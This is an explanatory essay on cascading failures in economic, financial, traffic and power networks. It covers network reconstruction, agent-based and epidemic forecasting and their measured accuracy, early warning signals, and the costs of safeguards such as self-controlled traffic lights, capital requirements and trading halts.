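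A better map of supply links would also be more dangerous. Pichler and colleagues warn that governments or others could use supply data as a weapon, and they want strict controls on access. A list of firms whose joint failure would stop much of an economy, like the pairs in the Ecuador study, would help saboteurs as well as regulators.

### How do researchers estimate missing links?

Often researchers know only how much each firm buys and sells in total. The maximum-entropy method then spreads the trade as evenly as these totals allow, because any other pattern would assume something that the data do not contain. It estimates the sales of firm $i$ to firm $j$ as

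$$x_{ij} = \frac{s_i\,b_j}{T},$$

where $s_i$ is everything that $i$ sells, $b_j$ is everything that $j$ buys, and $T$ is the total trade. In the car-seat example, this gives $100 \times 100 / 400 = 25$ seats for every pair. If each carmaker really had only one supplier, the estimate would match every total and get every link wrong. Whether the industry would then look too safe or too fragile depends on the carmakers' reserves.

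Newer versions also use the number of links, if researchers know or can guess it. A common one gives each pair a link with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{z\,s_i\,b_j}{1 + z\,s_i\,b_j}.$$

Researchers choose $z$ so that the expected number of links is right, and give each link that occurs the value $x_{ij}/p_{ij}$. With four links among the 16 possible pairs, each pair has a probability of one quarter, and each link carries 100 seats. The links now have a realistic size but are randomly placed. In each simulated network, a given carmaker has a probability of $0.75^4$, or about 32 per cent, of having no supplier. Researchers therefore generate many networks and report the range of results, as Bardoscia and colleagues did with their 100 networks of European banks.

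A few studies have compared such estimates with real networks. Paolo Emilio Mistrulli (2011) used data on actual loans between Italian banks and found that maximum entropy usually underestimated how far failures would spread, but sometimes overestimated it, depending on the banks' capital, the pattern of loans and how much lenders could recover. Kartik Anand, Ben Craig and Goetz von Peter (2015) tried the opposite approach on German banks, using as few links as the totals allow. This overestimated contagion while maximum entropy underestimated it, so they suggested using the two to give a range.

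Results for firms are similar. *Reconstructing firm-level input-output networks from partial information* (2023) tested a maximum-entropy method on Ecuador's tax records, assuming that researchers know who trades with whom but not for how much. The method reproduced the overall distribution of payments reasonably well but was less reliable for measures of each firm's importance to the system.

More information can improve the estimates. Devetak and Mandel (2026), in *Industry Aware Firm Level Network Reconstruction*, added official figures on trade between industries to a method for reconstructing firm networks and tested it on Hungarian data. The resulting network matched those figures much better than networks built with standard methods. The test is limited because the method builds the network from the same kind of figures, and a match between industries does not show that the links between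 particular firms are right.

*Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks* (2025) rebuilds national networks from public data on firm sizes and trade between industries. For Japan, it reproduces the heavy-tailed distribution of links found in the real network. In simulated failures on these networks, none of a firm's size, number of links or industry was a good predictor of the damage its failure would cause. Because the method places links mainly by size and industry, a reconstructed network may show roughly how common firms whose failure would do serious damage are, but it is weak evidence that any particular firm is one of them.

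## What kinds of model are proposed, and how well do they predict?

Predicting what happens after a failure requires a model, even with complete data on loans, sales or voltages. FuturICT planned a very large one, the Living Earth Simulator, to combine data from the Planetary Nervous System with simulations of social, economic, technical and environmental change.

### The Living Earth Simulator

*Towards a Living Earth Simulator* (Paolucci, Kossman and colleagues, 2013) proposes a simulator that would answer three kinds of question: what is happening now, what would happen if someone intervened, and what could happen next. The simulator would link many models that share data. *FuturICT* compares the planned library of models to an app store. It rules out simulating a copy of every person on Earth, because each model should contain only what it needs to answer its question. *New Ways to Promote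 Sustainability and Social Well-Being* (2013) calls the simulator a "Policy Wind Tunnel", in which people could test a policy before adopting it.

Paolucci and colleagues give the example of GLEAM, an existing epidemic simulator that combines data on where people live, how they travel and how a disease spreads. They asked what would happen if 30 per cent of people with symptoms took antiviral drugs in a pandemic like the 2009 swine flu. In the simulation, the drugs delayed the epidemic by several weeks. This kind of result can help a health ministry decide how much of the drugs to store, but it does not predict when a pandemic will begin.

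Nobody built the full simulator.

### Can society have weather forecasts?

*Race is on for EU's $1.3 billion science projects* (Jordans, 2013) reported that people would use FuturICT to explore possible futures much as meteorologists forecast the weather. Weather forecasts are useful even though they reach only days ahead. According to *FuturICT*, each Swiss citizen pays 10 francs a year for them and gets five times that in benefits.

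Meteorologists know the physical laws of the atmosphere and can check their forecasts every day, but social scientists have no such agreed laws. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) lists nine kinds of rule for how strategies and opinions spread, such as copying the most successful neighbour or following the majority, but nobody had established by experiment when each rule applies.

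Another difference is that people react to forecasts and the weather does not. *From Social Data Mining to Forecasting Socio-Economic Crisis* (2010) accepts this objection but argues that forecasters can allow for the reaction. Suppose 80 per cent of drivers would use a bridge if they heard no forecast, and a forecast of heavy traffic puts some of them off. If the forecast share is $f$, let the actual share be

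$$0.8 - 0.6f.$$

If the forecast is 80 per cent, only 32 per cent use the bridge, but a forecast of 50 per cent comes true. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecast that comes true exists if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react.

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if everyone believed it. A bank may survive if everyone thinks it is safe, but there will be a run if everyone expects one. *Critical Market Crashes* considers a public warning that share prices will fall by 20 to 30 per cent within one to two months. If nobody believes the warning and prices fall, critics may call the warning a lucky guess. If everybody believes it, panic selling may cause the crash. Or enough investors may take sensible precautions to prevent the crash, which makes a useful warning look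 like a false alarm. The success rate of public forecasts can therefore be a misleading measure of the model behind them.

### Why not model an average person?

*The FuturICT Knowledge Accelerator* urged economists to go beyond perfectly selfish actors, equilibrium and "representative agents". It criticised the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the kind that central banks use most. In the model's traditional form, one typical household and typical firms plan optimally, and the economy returns to balance after each shock.

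Averages can hide households that cannot pay their bills. If every household has €5,000 in savings and loses €4,000 of income, all of them can still pay. If half have €10,000 and the rest have nothing, average savings are the same, but the same loss leaves half unable to pay. A model with a single average household also cannot represent households lending to each other or joining a run on a bank. Economists usually solve dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models with approximations that hold only near the steady state, which removes much of the feedback that could turn a bad quarter into a crisis.

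Economists have a strong objection to models that give up optimal behaviour. Modellers can then choose from countless other rules, and with enough freedom they can fit any historical data. Christopher Sims called this the "wilderness of bounded rationality". Robert Lucas also argued in 1976 that people change their habits when policy changes, so a rule estimated under the old policy may fail under the new one. This is a serious problem for a policy wind tunnel, which is meant to test new policies.

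The DSGE models that critics target have also changed. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) describes newer versions that include troubled banks, people who learn from experience, or many different households. Models that include financial troubles forecast better in periods of financial distress but worse in calm ones, and economists have rarely used the versions with many households for forecasting.

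### How to build an economy out of agents

*Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces the use of real data in agent-based models of whole economies back to Bergmann, whose 1974 model reproduced American statistics for 1967 to 1970. Poledna and colleagues built a much larger one for Austria:

1. **Create the agents.** The model has one simulated person for every resident, 4.7 million of them in the labour force and 4.1 million outside it. It also has firms in 62 industries, government bodies and a banking sector.
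2. **Set the starting point.** Official statistics determine output, industry sizes and tax rates, so that the simulated economy matches the real one in a chosen quarter.
3. **Write simple rules.** Households spend about 94 per cent of their income on consumption, for instance, and firms repay 5 per cent of their debt each quarter.
4. **Give the agents expectations.** They forecast growth and inflation from the latest values, using a rule fitted to past data.
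5. **Let them trade.** Customers look for sellers and firms look for workers, and some find nobody.
6. **Update the accounts** and start the next quarter.
7. **Repeat the simulation** 500 times with different random shocks, and average the results.

Choosing a model's numbers is called calibration. Poledna and colleagues took most of their model's numbers directly from statistics, which left them less room to adjust it until it fit. This partly answers Sims's objection, though they still had to choose the model's rules.

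The model was tested by starting it in each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019 and forecasting up to three years ahead. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for Austria's GDP, in per cent, calculated from the published figures. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count more.

| Model | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
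| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |
| DSGE model | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| AR(1): past GDP growth only | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| VAR(1): eight statistics together | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| VECM: the same eight, with long-run links | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |

The agent-based model was about as accurate as the DSGE model, which supports the team's claim that it can compete. But the AR(1), a one-line rule that uses only past growth, did equally well, and the VECM, a purely statistical model, had the smallest errors. Three years ahead, the agent-based model's error was 49 per cent lower than the VAR's, mainly because the VAR was so inaccurate.

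The test covered a decade, which contains only three separate three-year periods, so it could hardly detect a moderate difference between models. Nobody could have made these exact forecasts at the time, because the test used data that statisticians had later revised, and Austria's tables of trade between industries appear four to five years late. The main advantage of the agent-based model is its detail, which lets it also forecast single industries and simulate a lockdown.

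### Do newer economic models do better?

The 2024 paper *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* reports a clearer success. It compares three-year forecasts for 38 countries from a new agent-based model, the Austrian team's design and an AR(1) model. With its seven most influential settings adjusted, mainly those for firms' production targets, the new model had lower errors for GDP, inflation, household consumption, government consumption and investment in 33 of the countries.

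Hommes and Poledna (2026), in *Forecasting economic crises*, applied the approach to the euro area. Their model predicts the start of the 2008 recession without an external shock, which standard models had failed to do. An earlier version, *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model*, also reports better forecasts than DSGE and VAR models. This is good evidence that a crisis can grow out of the state of an economy, but weaker evidence that the model would have given a useful warning, because the researchers built it after the crisis. Better tests will be whether it predicts the next recession and how often it predicts recessions that don't happen.

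*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) lists agent-based models from the Bank of Canada and the Bank of Italy. It also says that decades of new methods have improved economic forecasts only modestly, and that DSGE models do no better than simple benchmarks beyond one quarter. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which describes the Bank of Italy's software, notes that agent-based models often need more computing power and more calibration than DSGE models.

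### Forecasts during COVID-19

In January 2020 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3 per cent that year. In June it forecast a fall of 4.9 per cent, and the actual fall was about 3 per cent. Economic models could not have predicted the virus, so it is fairer to test them on how well they predicted the effects of lockdowns once governments had announced them.

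Anton Pichler, Marco Pangallo and colleagues accurately forecast the fall in British output in 2020. Their model included which industries had to close, which inputs each industry could not do without and how large its stocks were. In spring 2020 they predicted that output in the second quarter would be 21.5 per cent lower than at the end of 2019. It was 22.1 per cent lower, while the median forecast from other institutions was a fall of 16.6 per cent. The model follows shortages from one industry to the next, but it is not agent-based. Poledna and colleagues forecast that Austria's recovery could take several years, much as the country's main forecasting institutes did. Austrian output passed its 2019 level in 2022.

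Epidemic forecasters produced a much larger record. From April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups and compared them with a baseline that assumed the latest weekly figure would continue. Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) evaluated forecasts of deaths up to October 2021 and found that two thirds of the 27 models beat the baseline. An ensemble that combined the groups' forecasts was the most consistently accurate.

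Forecasts of cases were least reliable when the numbers changed fastest. Velma Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that as cases rose in three large waves, ranges that should have contained the actual number 95 per cent of the time did so less than half the time. For flu, Sarabeth Mathis and colleagues (2024) reported that only 6 of 23 models beat a simple baseline in the 2021–22 season, though 12 of 18 did the next season.

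AI may improve these results. In 2025 Eser Aygün and colleagues at Google described an AI system that writes and tests forecasting programs. In a test on past data, fourteen of its programs predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the official American ensemble.

### Synthetic populations

Models of smoking or commuting require data on who lives where, but census offices rarely release individual records. Researchers therefore generate a synthetic population, a list of invented people whose combined characteristics match official totals. Suppose a town has 600 younger and 400 older adults, and 300 of the 1,000 smoke. Without other information, the computer applies the same smoking rate to both groups and creates 180 younger and 120 older smokers, much as the maximum-entropy method spreads trade evenly between firms. Researchers can then correct the split using a survey of smoking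 by age.

*Data and models for exploring sustainability of human well-being* (2012) set out FuturICT's proposal to do this for the whole world. CoeGSS, the computing centre for global systems science, worked on part of the idea from 2015 to 2018. The Global Climate Forum's *CoeGSS* lists three pilot studies, on the spread of health habits, the growth of cities and the possibility of green growth.

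The centre delivered software for generating synthetic populations on supercomputers, and prototype simulations for the pilots. The health pilot modelled smoking, and the urban pilot linked transport with property prices. The green growth pilot simulated the spread of electric cars, and the Forum later used a version for Germany in workshops on transport policy. These simulations explored scenarios rather than forecasting outcomes for specific dates, so they have no record of accuracy to compare with that of the economic models. They also covered much less than the "real-time assessments of global risks" in the project's objective on CORDIS.

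The successor project, HiDALGO, began in 2018. HiPEAC's *HPC and Big Data Technologies for Global Systems* describes the project's aim as simulating systems that depend on each other. Its pilots covered migration, air pollution in cities and the spread of messages on social networks. The migration work built on Flee, an agent-based model of refugees. In 2017, Diana Suleimenova, David Bell and Derek Groen tested Flee on three African conflicts, and it predicted more than 75 per cent of refugees' destinations correctly after the first 12 days. Flee took the total number of refugees from United Nations records and predicted only where they would go. Aid agencies can use such forecasts to decide which camps need supplies.

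### When, how likely, and under what conditions?

*FuturICT* distinguishes forecasting when something will happen from predicting the conditions under which it is likely. A third goal, between these two, is to estimate the chance of a cascade in a given period. Helbing thinks that exact dates generally cannot be predicted in social systems, but that the other two goals are realistic. On a crowded motorway, for instance, one lorry overtaking another will eventually cause a jam, but nobody can predict which lorry or when.

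The case for using models to predict conditions is strongest where researchers can run experiments, as they did with cars on a ring road. But a model that assumes the wrong mechanism can get the conditions wrong, as overload models would have done for Spain's 2025 blackout.

Estimating the chance of a rare cascade is harder than Helbing suggests. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a banking collapse at 1 per cent and another at 2 per cent. The chance of 50 years without a collapse is 61 per cent if the first is right and 36 per cent if the second is, so 50 calm years would do little to show which expert is right. Forecasters can check such estimates much sooner if they have many similar cases, such as small blackouts or hundreds of districts at risk of violence, provided these resemble the disasters they care about.

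Forecasts for specific dates are sometimes possible. Epidemiologists can often predict next week's deaths fairly well because many of those who will die are already infected, and *FuturICT* itself describes short-term forecasts as likely to work. The poor record in forecasting new outbreaks of violence suggests that Helbing's pessimism is better justified for the start of rare events. There may also be a limit to prediction that no amount of data can remove. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) tried to predict how widely messages would spread on Twitter. Even with very detailed data on users and their past success, its best models explained less than half the variation. If the rest is due to chance, even a perfect model can give only probabilities.

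### Does slow recovery give a warning?

Some researchers look for signs that a tipping point is near. As a stable system approaches a tipping point of the common kind, the growth rate $\lambda$ of small disturbances rises towards zero and they take longer to fade. If someone measures the system at regular intervals $\Delta t$, the share of a deviation that remains at the next measurement is

$$\rho = e^{\lambda \Delta t}.$$

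Random shocks with variance $\sigma^2$ then keep the system fluctuating with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

When $\rho$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the time a deviation takes to halve grows from one interval to almost seven, and the variance grows from $1.3\sigma^2$ to $5.3\sigma^2$. It may therefore be a warning when successive measurements become more alike and their swings get larger.

The method has worked in experiments. Lei Dai and colleagues (2012) saw both signals in yeast before the populations collapsed. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to a lake and found warning signals more than a year before its food web had fully changed.

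The evidence from financial markets is less encouraging. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) found that share prices became more variable before major crashes but did not recover more slowly from small disturbances. Greater variability alone can be a false alarm, because larger outside shocks also cause it. A system can also fail without warning if a large shock hits it while it still recovers quickly from small ones.

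Studying only past collapses makes early warning signals seem more reliable than they are. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2012) simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but sometimes collapsed by chance. Many of the systems that collapsed showed apparent warning signals beforehand. A fair test must therefore include similar systems that survived.

Using such signals to predict the date of a collapse is even harder. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that a major system of Atlantic Ocean currents would collapse between 2025 and 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) showed that other reasonable assumptions and data gave dates from 2050 to 8065. Kertész and colleagues say that warning signals have appeared in social media activity and polarised opinions, but they list predicting real transitions from noisy, live data as future work.

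### Can language models stand in for people?

A modeller can describe a person to a language model and ask what that person would do, instead of writing a rule for each agent. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. It predicted their answers to a large social survey 85 per cent as accurately as they repeated their own answers two weeks later. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The predictions were also accurate for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained.

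Other tests went worse. Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people with their simulated twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation was about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's did. Yuan Gao and colleagues (2025) used a game in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 dollars and receive that amount, plus 20 dollars if they ask for exactly one dollar less than the other player. Almost none of the language-model methods they tried reproduced the spread of human choices. Kertész and colleagues see a similar pattern, in which the models do better when obvious features drive people's judgements than when intuitions conflict.

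Newer models may have improved, but too little variety would be a serious fault in a model of cascades. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square. One would riot alone, one would join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needs to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the riot stops at one person, though the average threshold has hardly changed. If a simulation gave everyone that average, about 50, nobody would start.

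### What practitioners say is wrong

In an October 2026 manifesto, Kertész and colleagues criticise their own field, social physics, which uses many of these methods. They say researchers have inferred that people influence each other when their behaviour was merely correlated, and have relied too much on data from the United States. They also say physicists have sometimes rediscovered what social scientists already knew. They warn that a detailed digital copy of a city may reproduce what happens there without explaining why.

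Kertész and colleagues also separate prediction from explanation. This matters for the Austrian results because the AR(1) model predicted GDP as well as the agent-based model but could not be used to predict which industries a lockdown would hurt. The agent-based model can be used for this, but its accuracy on GDP is little evidence that its industry predictions are right. The manifesto therefore recommends intervention tests as well as forecasts. Before a new tax or traffic rule starts, modellers could publish what they expect to happen with and without it, then compare places that adopt it with places that do not.

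## Can unstable systems be redesigned?

Helbing calls his remedy guided self-organisation. An authority sets and enforces rules for how the parts of a system interact, instead of commanding each part, and the parts then settle into a good pattern by themselves. Roads are the easiest place to test this, because a city can change one junction and measure the result.

Helbing's first argument against central control is that it requires too much computing. If a city has 50 junctions and each can give a green light to one of four directions, there are about $10^{30}$ possible settings at any moment, and the traffic changes before a computer can compare them. Traffic centres therefore use plans prepared for typical conditions. In *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, Lämmer and Helbing (2008) object that typical conditions never occur exactly, and they would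 rather have 95 per cent of the best possible performance in the actual traffic than 100 per cent in an average situation.

This rules out perfect central control, but local control is not perfect either, and a central computer could also use a good approximation. Local control also lets a junction respond at once to the cars it detects and keep working when its connection to the centre fails. Helbing accepted in 2010 that the best solutions probably combine central and local control.

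### Five safeguards and their costs

In his *Nature* article, Helbing recommends five kinds of safeguard for systems at risk of cascades. He says little about their costs, which can be considerable.

| Safeguard | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A backup that works on a different principle | A second control system running beside the first | Paying for and maintaining two systems |
| A limit on size | Smaller banks | Less pooling of risks, and often higher running costs |
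| Breaking points | Fuses, crumple zones in cars | Damage to whatever is at the breaking point |
| Deliberate slowing | A fee on trades that applies when markets fall | Useful reactions slow down too |
| Fewer links | A sparser network of loans | Less help from outside after a local shock |

Backups also protect less when they can fail for the same reason as the main system. If two systems each fail 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down at once 0.01 per cent of the time. If a tenth of each system's failures have a shared cause, the figure rises to about 0.11 per cent. This is why Helbing wants backups to differ, but it is hard to make them truly different. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) compared 27 independently written versions of a program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

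### Traffic lights that control themselves

Lämmer and Helbing took their idea from pedestrians who meet at a narrow passage. The side with more people waiting pushes harder and gets through for a while, until the pressure on the other side is greater. In their system, a computer at each junction does the following:

1. It uses sensors to estimate how many cars on each street it could let through before the queue clears ($\hat n$), and how many seconds of green that would take ($\hat g$).
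2. It gives each street a priority,

$$\pi = \frac{\hat n}{\tau_{\text{pen}} + \tau + \hat g},$$

where $\tau$ is the time the lights need to change and $\tau_{\text{pen}}$ is the average extra delay, from changing the lights back later, for cars that lose their green.

3. It gives green to the street with the highest priority.
4. If a street's queue gets too long, it serves that street first, whatever the priorities are.

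Suppose a one-lane side street has a green light and its last three cars need 6 seconds to get through. On the two-lane main street, 20 cars are waiting and need 20 seconds, and each change of the lights takes 5 seconds. Clearing the side street first would delay the 20 cars by 6 seconds each, or 120 seconds in total. Switching at once would delay the three cars by 30 seconds each, or 90 seconds in total, because they would wait for two changes and for the main street to clear. The priorities are $3/6 = 0.5$ for the side street and $20/30 \approx 0.67$ for the main street, so the lights switch.

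If cars keep arriving on the main street, the side street could wait for a very long time. The rule about long queues prevents this. A queue counts as too long when it reaches

$$n_{\text{crit}} = Q\,T\,\frac{T_{\max} - z}{T_{\max} - T}.$$

Here $Q$ is the rate at which cars arrive, $T$ is the desired time between one green and the next, $T_{\max}$ is the longest time allowed, and $z$ is the time it is actually taking. Suppose a car arrives every 20 seconds, $T$ is 120 seconds and $T_{\max}$ is 180 seconds. Six waiting cars are then enough to get the street a green light when $z$ is 120 seconds, and three are enough at 150 seconds. At 180 seconds, the street gets a green light however few cars are waiting.

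Neither rule works well alone. In a simulated junction, the priority rule failed when traffic used more than about 60 per cent of the capacity, because the side streets got too little green time. The rule about long queues always did worse than an ordinary fixed cycle. Together, the two rules did better than the fixed cycle at every level of traffic. They also shortened queues in a simulated network of 81 junctions, where the lights developed partly regular rhythms that nobody had programmed. But the comparison in that network is weak, because the fixed cycles started at random times at different junctions, whereas engineers normally coordinate neighbouring lights.

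### A field test in Lucerne

Two junctions on Tribschenstrasse in Lucerne, Switzerland, provided a harder test. About 18,000 vehicles and 700 buses use the street each day, and pedestrians sometimes waited a very long time. Self-controlled lights replaced the previous system on 19 January 2020. *Wirkungsanalyse Selbst-Steuerung* (Genser, Neuenschwander and Kouvelas, 2020) compares the two systems, both of which responded to traffic. *Praxistest in Luzern zeigt* (Karrer, Bartsch and colleagues, 2021) describes the previous one as well configured and up to date. The newer version of self-control used in Lucerne generates about 10,000 possible schedules a second and selects the best one for the next two minutes.

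The city government reported shorter waits for all road users and no disadvantage for buses, with the largest gains outside rush hours (Stadt Luzern, 2020). It kept the system and decided to consider other sites.

The method can therefore work on a real street, but a test at two junctions cannot show whether it prevents congestion across a city. Lämmer, one of Karrer's co-authors, founded a company that grew out of the firm running the test, though researchers at ETH Zurich did the evaluation. Someone still has to set the system's goals, for example by deciding how much a minute of a pedestrian's time counts against a minute of a driver's.

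### Local rules that make traffic worse

Lämmer and Helbing describe two neighbouring junctions that follow the sensible rule of keeping a street's light green until its queue has cleared. Each junction works well alone, but when roads connect them, the queues can grow without limit even though the junctions have enough capacity. At times both keep the light green for a street that has already emptied, while cars they could be serving wait at a red light. Lämmer and Helbing's own method kept the queues short in the same network.

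Roundabouts use an even simpler local rule, in which drivers give way to cars already in the ring. In *Slower but Faster*, Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing (2026) simulated 16 junctions and found that roundabouts on a regular grid caused less delay than any kind of traffic light. On an irregular street plan, roundabouts also did best in light and moderate traffic, but they broke down when average demand reached about 3.1 times the base level. In the heaviest traffic with surges, only 29 to 65 per cent of cars finished their trips. Full rings blocked each other, and drivers waiting to enter found no gap.

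Traffic lights can break such a deadlock by stopping one stream of cars. In simulations of the heaviest traffic, the average delay stayed below 90 seconds with self-organising lights but reached 611 seconds with fixed cycles. The simulations left out pedestrians, cyclists and lorries, and drivers could not change their route. Some Swiss towns have had similar trouble at rush hour, and Dailisan and colleagues report that Lucerne plans to replace seven roundabouts.

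The study's title refers to a comparison on the regular grid, where traffic moved as fast with roundabouts and a limit of about 40 km/h as with ordinary traffic-responsive lights and a limit of 50 km/h. However, lowering the limit in the roundabout network always slowed traffic. The gain came from the roundabouts, so the result does not support slowing a system down for its own sake.

### One car that smooths out a jam

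Raphael Stern and colleagues (2018) repeated the Japanese ring-road experiment in Arizona with about 20 cars, one of which a computer could control. After stop-and-go waves had formed, the computer kept its car close to the average speed, while the other drivers had no new rule to follow. In the best run the waves almost disappeared, fuel use fell by about 40 per cent and the flow of cars rose by about 14 per cent.

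The automated car needs a gap in front of it to do this. Suppose the car ahead repeatedly drives at 10 metres per second for 10 seconds and then stands still for 10 seconds. A car moving steadily at 5 metres per second falls 50 metres behind and then catches up again, so neither it nor the cars behind it have to brake. On a motorway other drivers may move into the gap, which they can't do on a single-lane ring.

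In November 2022 the CIRCLES project, led by American universities, put 100 automated cars into the morning rush on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Amaury Hayat and colleagues (2023) found that a single controlled car in one of the four lanes made the speeds around it more even. Nathan Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), members of the team, reported fuel savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars. These savings are weaker evidence than the ring experiment, because drivers near an automated car may have met different traffic from those further away. They also do not show that the motorway carried more cars. The automated cars combined their own sensor readings with target speeds from a central planner, so the experiment did not test purely local control.

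Automation can also make the waves worse. George Gunter and colleagues (2020) tested the adaptive cruise control of seven car models on sale in the United States and found that all of them amplified disturbances. In a line of identical cars, a 6-mile-per-hour change in speed at the front grew to 25 miles per hour further back.

### Firebreaks and useful links

The cost of breaking points is easy to see in a forest. Suppose one fire will start somewhere in a forest of area $A$ and burn the whole compartment it starts in. With $n$ equal compartments it burns $A/n$, but separating them means clearing about $c$ hectares of trees per compartment. The total loss is

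$$\frac{A}{n} + cn,$$

which is smallest when $n = \sqrt{A/c}$. For a forest of 10,000 hectares with $c = 25$, the best number is 20 compartments, and the loss is about 1,000 hectares. With 5 compartments it is about 2,100 hectares, and with 50 it is about 1,450.

Real firebreaks rarely stop a large fire by themselves. Alexandra Syphard and colleagues (2011) studied 30 years of fires in four Californian national forests and found that firebreaks mattered mainly when they gave firefighters access. Helbing likewise says that even large resources have little chance of stopping a cascade in a network after a long delay. He recommends building networks as strongly linked groups with weak links between them, so that operators can separate the groups quickly.

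Removing all the links between groups would be a mistake if the groups also use them to help each other. Charles Brummitt, Raissa D'Souza and Elizabeth Leicht (2012) connected two networks that behaved like sandpiles. With a few connections, each network could pass some of its load to the other, and its largest cascades became rarer. With many connections, large cascades spread from one network to the other. Each new connection also let the networks hold more load, which made the largest cascades bigger.

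For two similar networks, the risk was lowest when roughly 7 or 8 per cent of nodes had a link to the other network. This figure applies only to the model. More generally, the best number of links differs between networks with different capacities, so their owners may disagree about how many to build.

### Halting a falling market

A trading halt gives people time to think, but it can also make them rush to sell before it starts. On 4 January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. Prices hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. Hui Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in a model that such a rule can lower prices and make them more volatile as they approach the limit.

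American trading halts have a better record than China's. In March 2020, falls of 7 per cent stopped trading for 15 minutes on four different days. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had helped to calm the market, though the exchanges were judging their own rule. The American halts may have worked better partly because the next limit is at 13 per cent, so traders had less reason to fear a second halt. Helbing's fee on trades in a falling market could cause the same rush as China's rule, because traders would want to sell before it applied.

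### More capital for banks

In the earlier example of four creditors that share a loss, doubling each bank's capital from 4 to 8 doubles the loss they can absorb together, from 16 to 32. However, Òscar Jordà and colleagues (2021) studied 17 countries from 1870 onwards and found that banking crises were no less likely when capital ratios were higher, although economies with better-capitalised banks recovered faster. Capital may still prevent some crises, because banks may hold more of it in riskier times, which would hide its effect.

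Banks can also raise their capital ratio by lending less. Reint Gropp and colleagues (2019) found that large European banks did this when regulators raised capital requirements in 2011, and that firms relying on these banks then grew more slowly. Rustom Irani and colleagues (2021) found that in the United States, non-bank lenders took over some of the loans that poorly capitalised banks gave up, so part of the risk moved to firms not covered by bank capital rules.

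### Splitting a power grid

In November 2006 a German grid operator switched off a line across the river Ems to let a ship pass. Lines elsewhere became overloaded, and Europe's grid split into three islands. Helbing uses this event as an example of a cascade, and it also shows how separation can help. More than 15 million households lost power, but no island collapsed completely, and operators rejoined all three within 40 minutes.

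An island survives only if its supply and demand can balance quickly. The western island had too little power in 2006, so automatic systems disconnected customers until demand matched supply. In April 2025 the separation of Spain and Portugal protected the rest of Europe but did not stop the Iberian grid from collapsing, because its voltage was already out of control. Engineers can make survival more likely by planning where a grid should split, so that each part has enough generation.

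### Who would agree to the new rules?

Galaz, Tallberg and colleagues (2017) argue that research on networked risks has ignored much of social science, so its recommendations rest on naive assumptions about how states and other actors behave. They want this research to draw on what social scientists know about international institutions, norms and law, crisis management, innovation and legitimacy. They consider it unclear whether anyone can govern networked environmental risks.

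Recent events support this objection. Limits on the size of banks can be hard to keep in a crisis. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS, the bank's largest rival, to take it over. This ended the immediate danger but left Switzerland with a bank whose assets were about twice the country's yearly output. Reducing links can also cause problems. The export restrictions on sulphur and fertiliser in 2026 cut trade links and made the shortage worse.

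Helbing suggests that firms might share the cost of a disaster in proportion to what they had gained. That would give them a reason to want safer rules, but the firms with the largest gains would also have the strongest reason to lobby against this arrangement.

Decentralisation also has a problem when everyone needs the same rule. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. No driver could have gained by switching first, and switching town by town would have been deadly. Conventions like this can arise without a central authority, but a country can rarely replace one safely without a common date.

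Governments sometimes agree on rules that change everyone's incentives. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to reducing their use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The economist Scott Barrett (2003) argued that these restrictions made joining worthwhile. This is close to what Helbing recommends, but states first had to negotiate a central agreement. Their task was also easier than it would be with energy or finance, because industry was developing substitutes.

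A redesign can also have unexpected effects. Dailisan and colleagues cite research on a road in Pisa where replacing traffic lights with roundabouts increased congestion. China could drop its trading halt within a week, but a new currency or a rebuilt power grid would be much harder to reverse. These risks are a reason to begin with small changes, even if the whole system needs a new design.

### Many centres instead of one

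Elinor Ostrom defended a middle position called polycentric governance, in which many authorities of different sizes make their own rules but take each other into account and can learn from one another. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren had used the idea in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas. When Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied the police in such areas, they found that the best size depended on the task. Small and medium-sized departments generally did better at patrols and at responding to calls, while larger organisations had an advantage in running crime laboratories.

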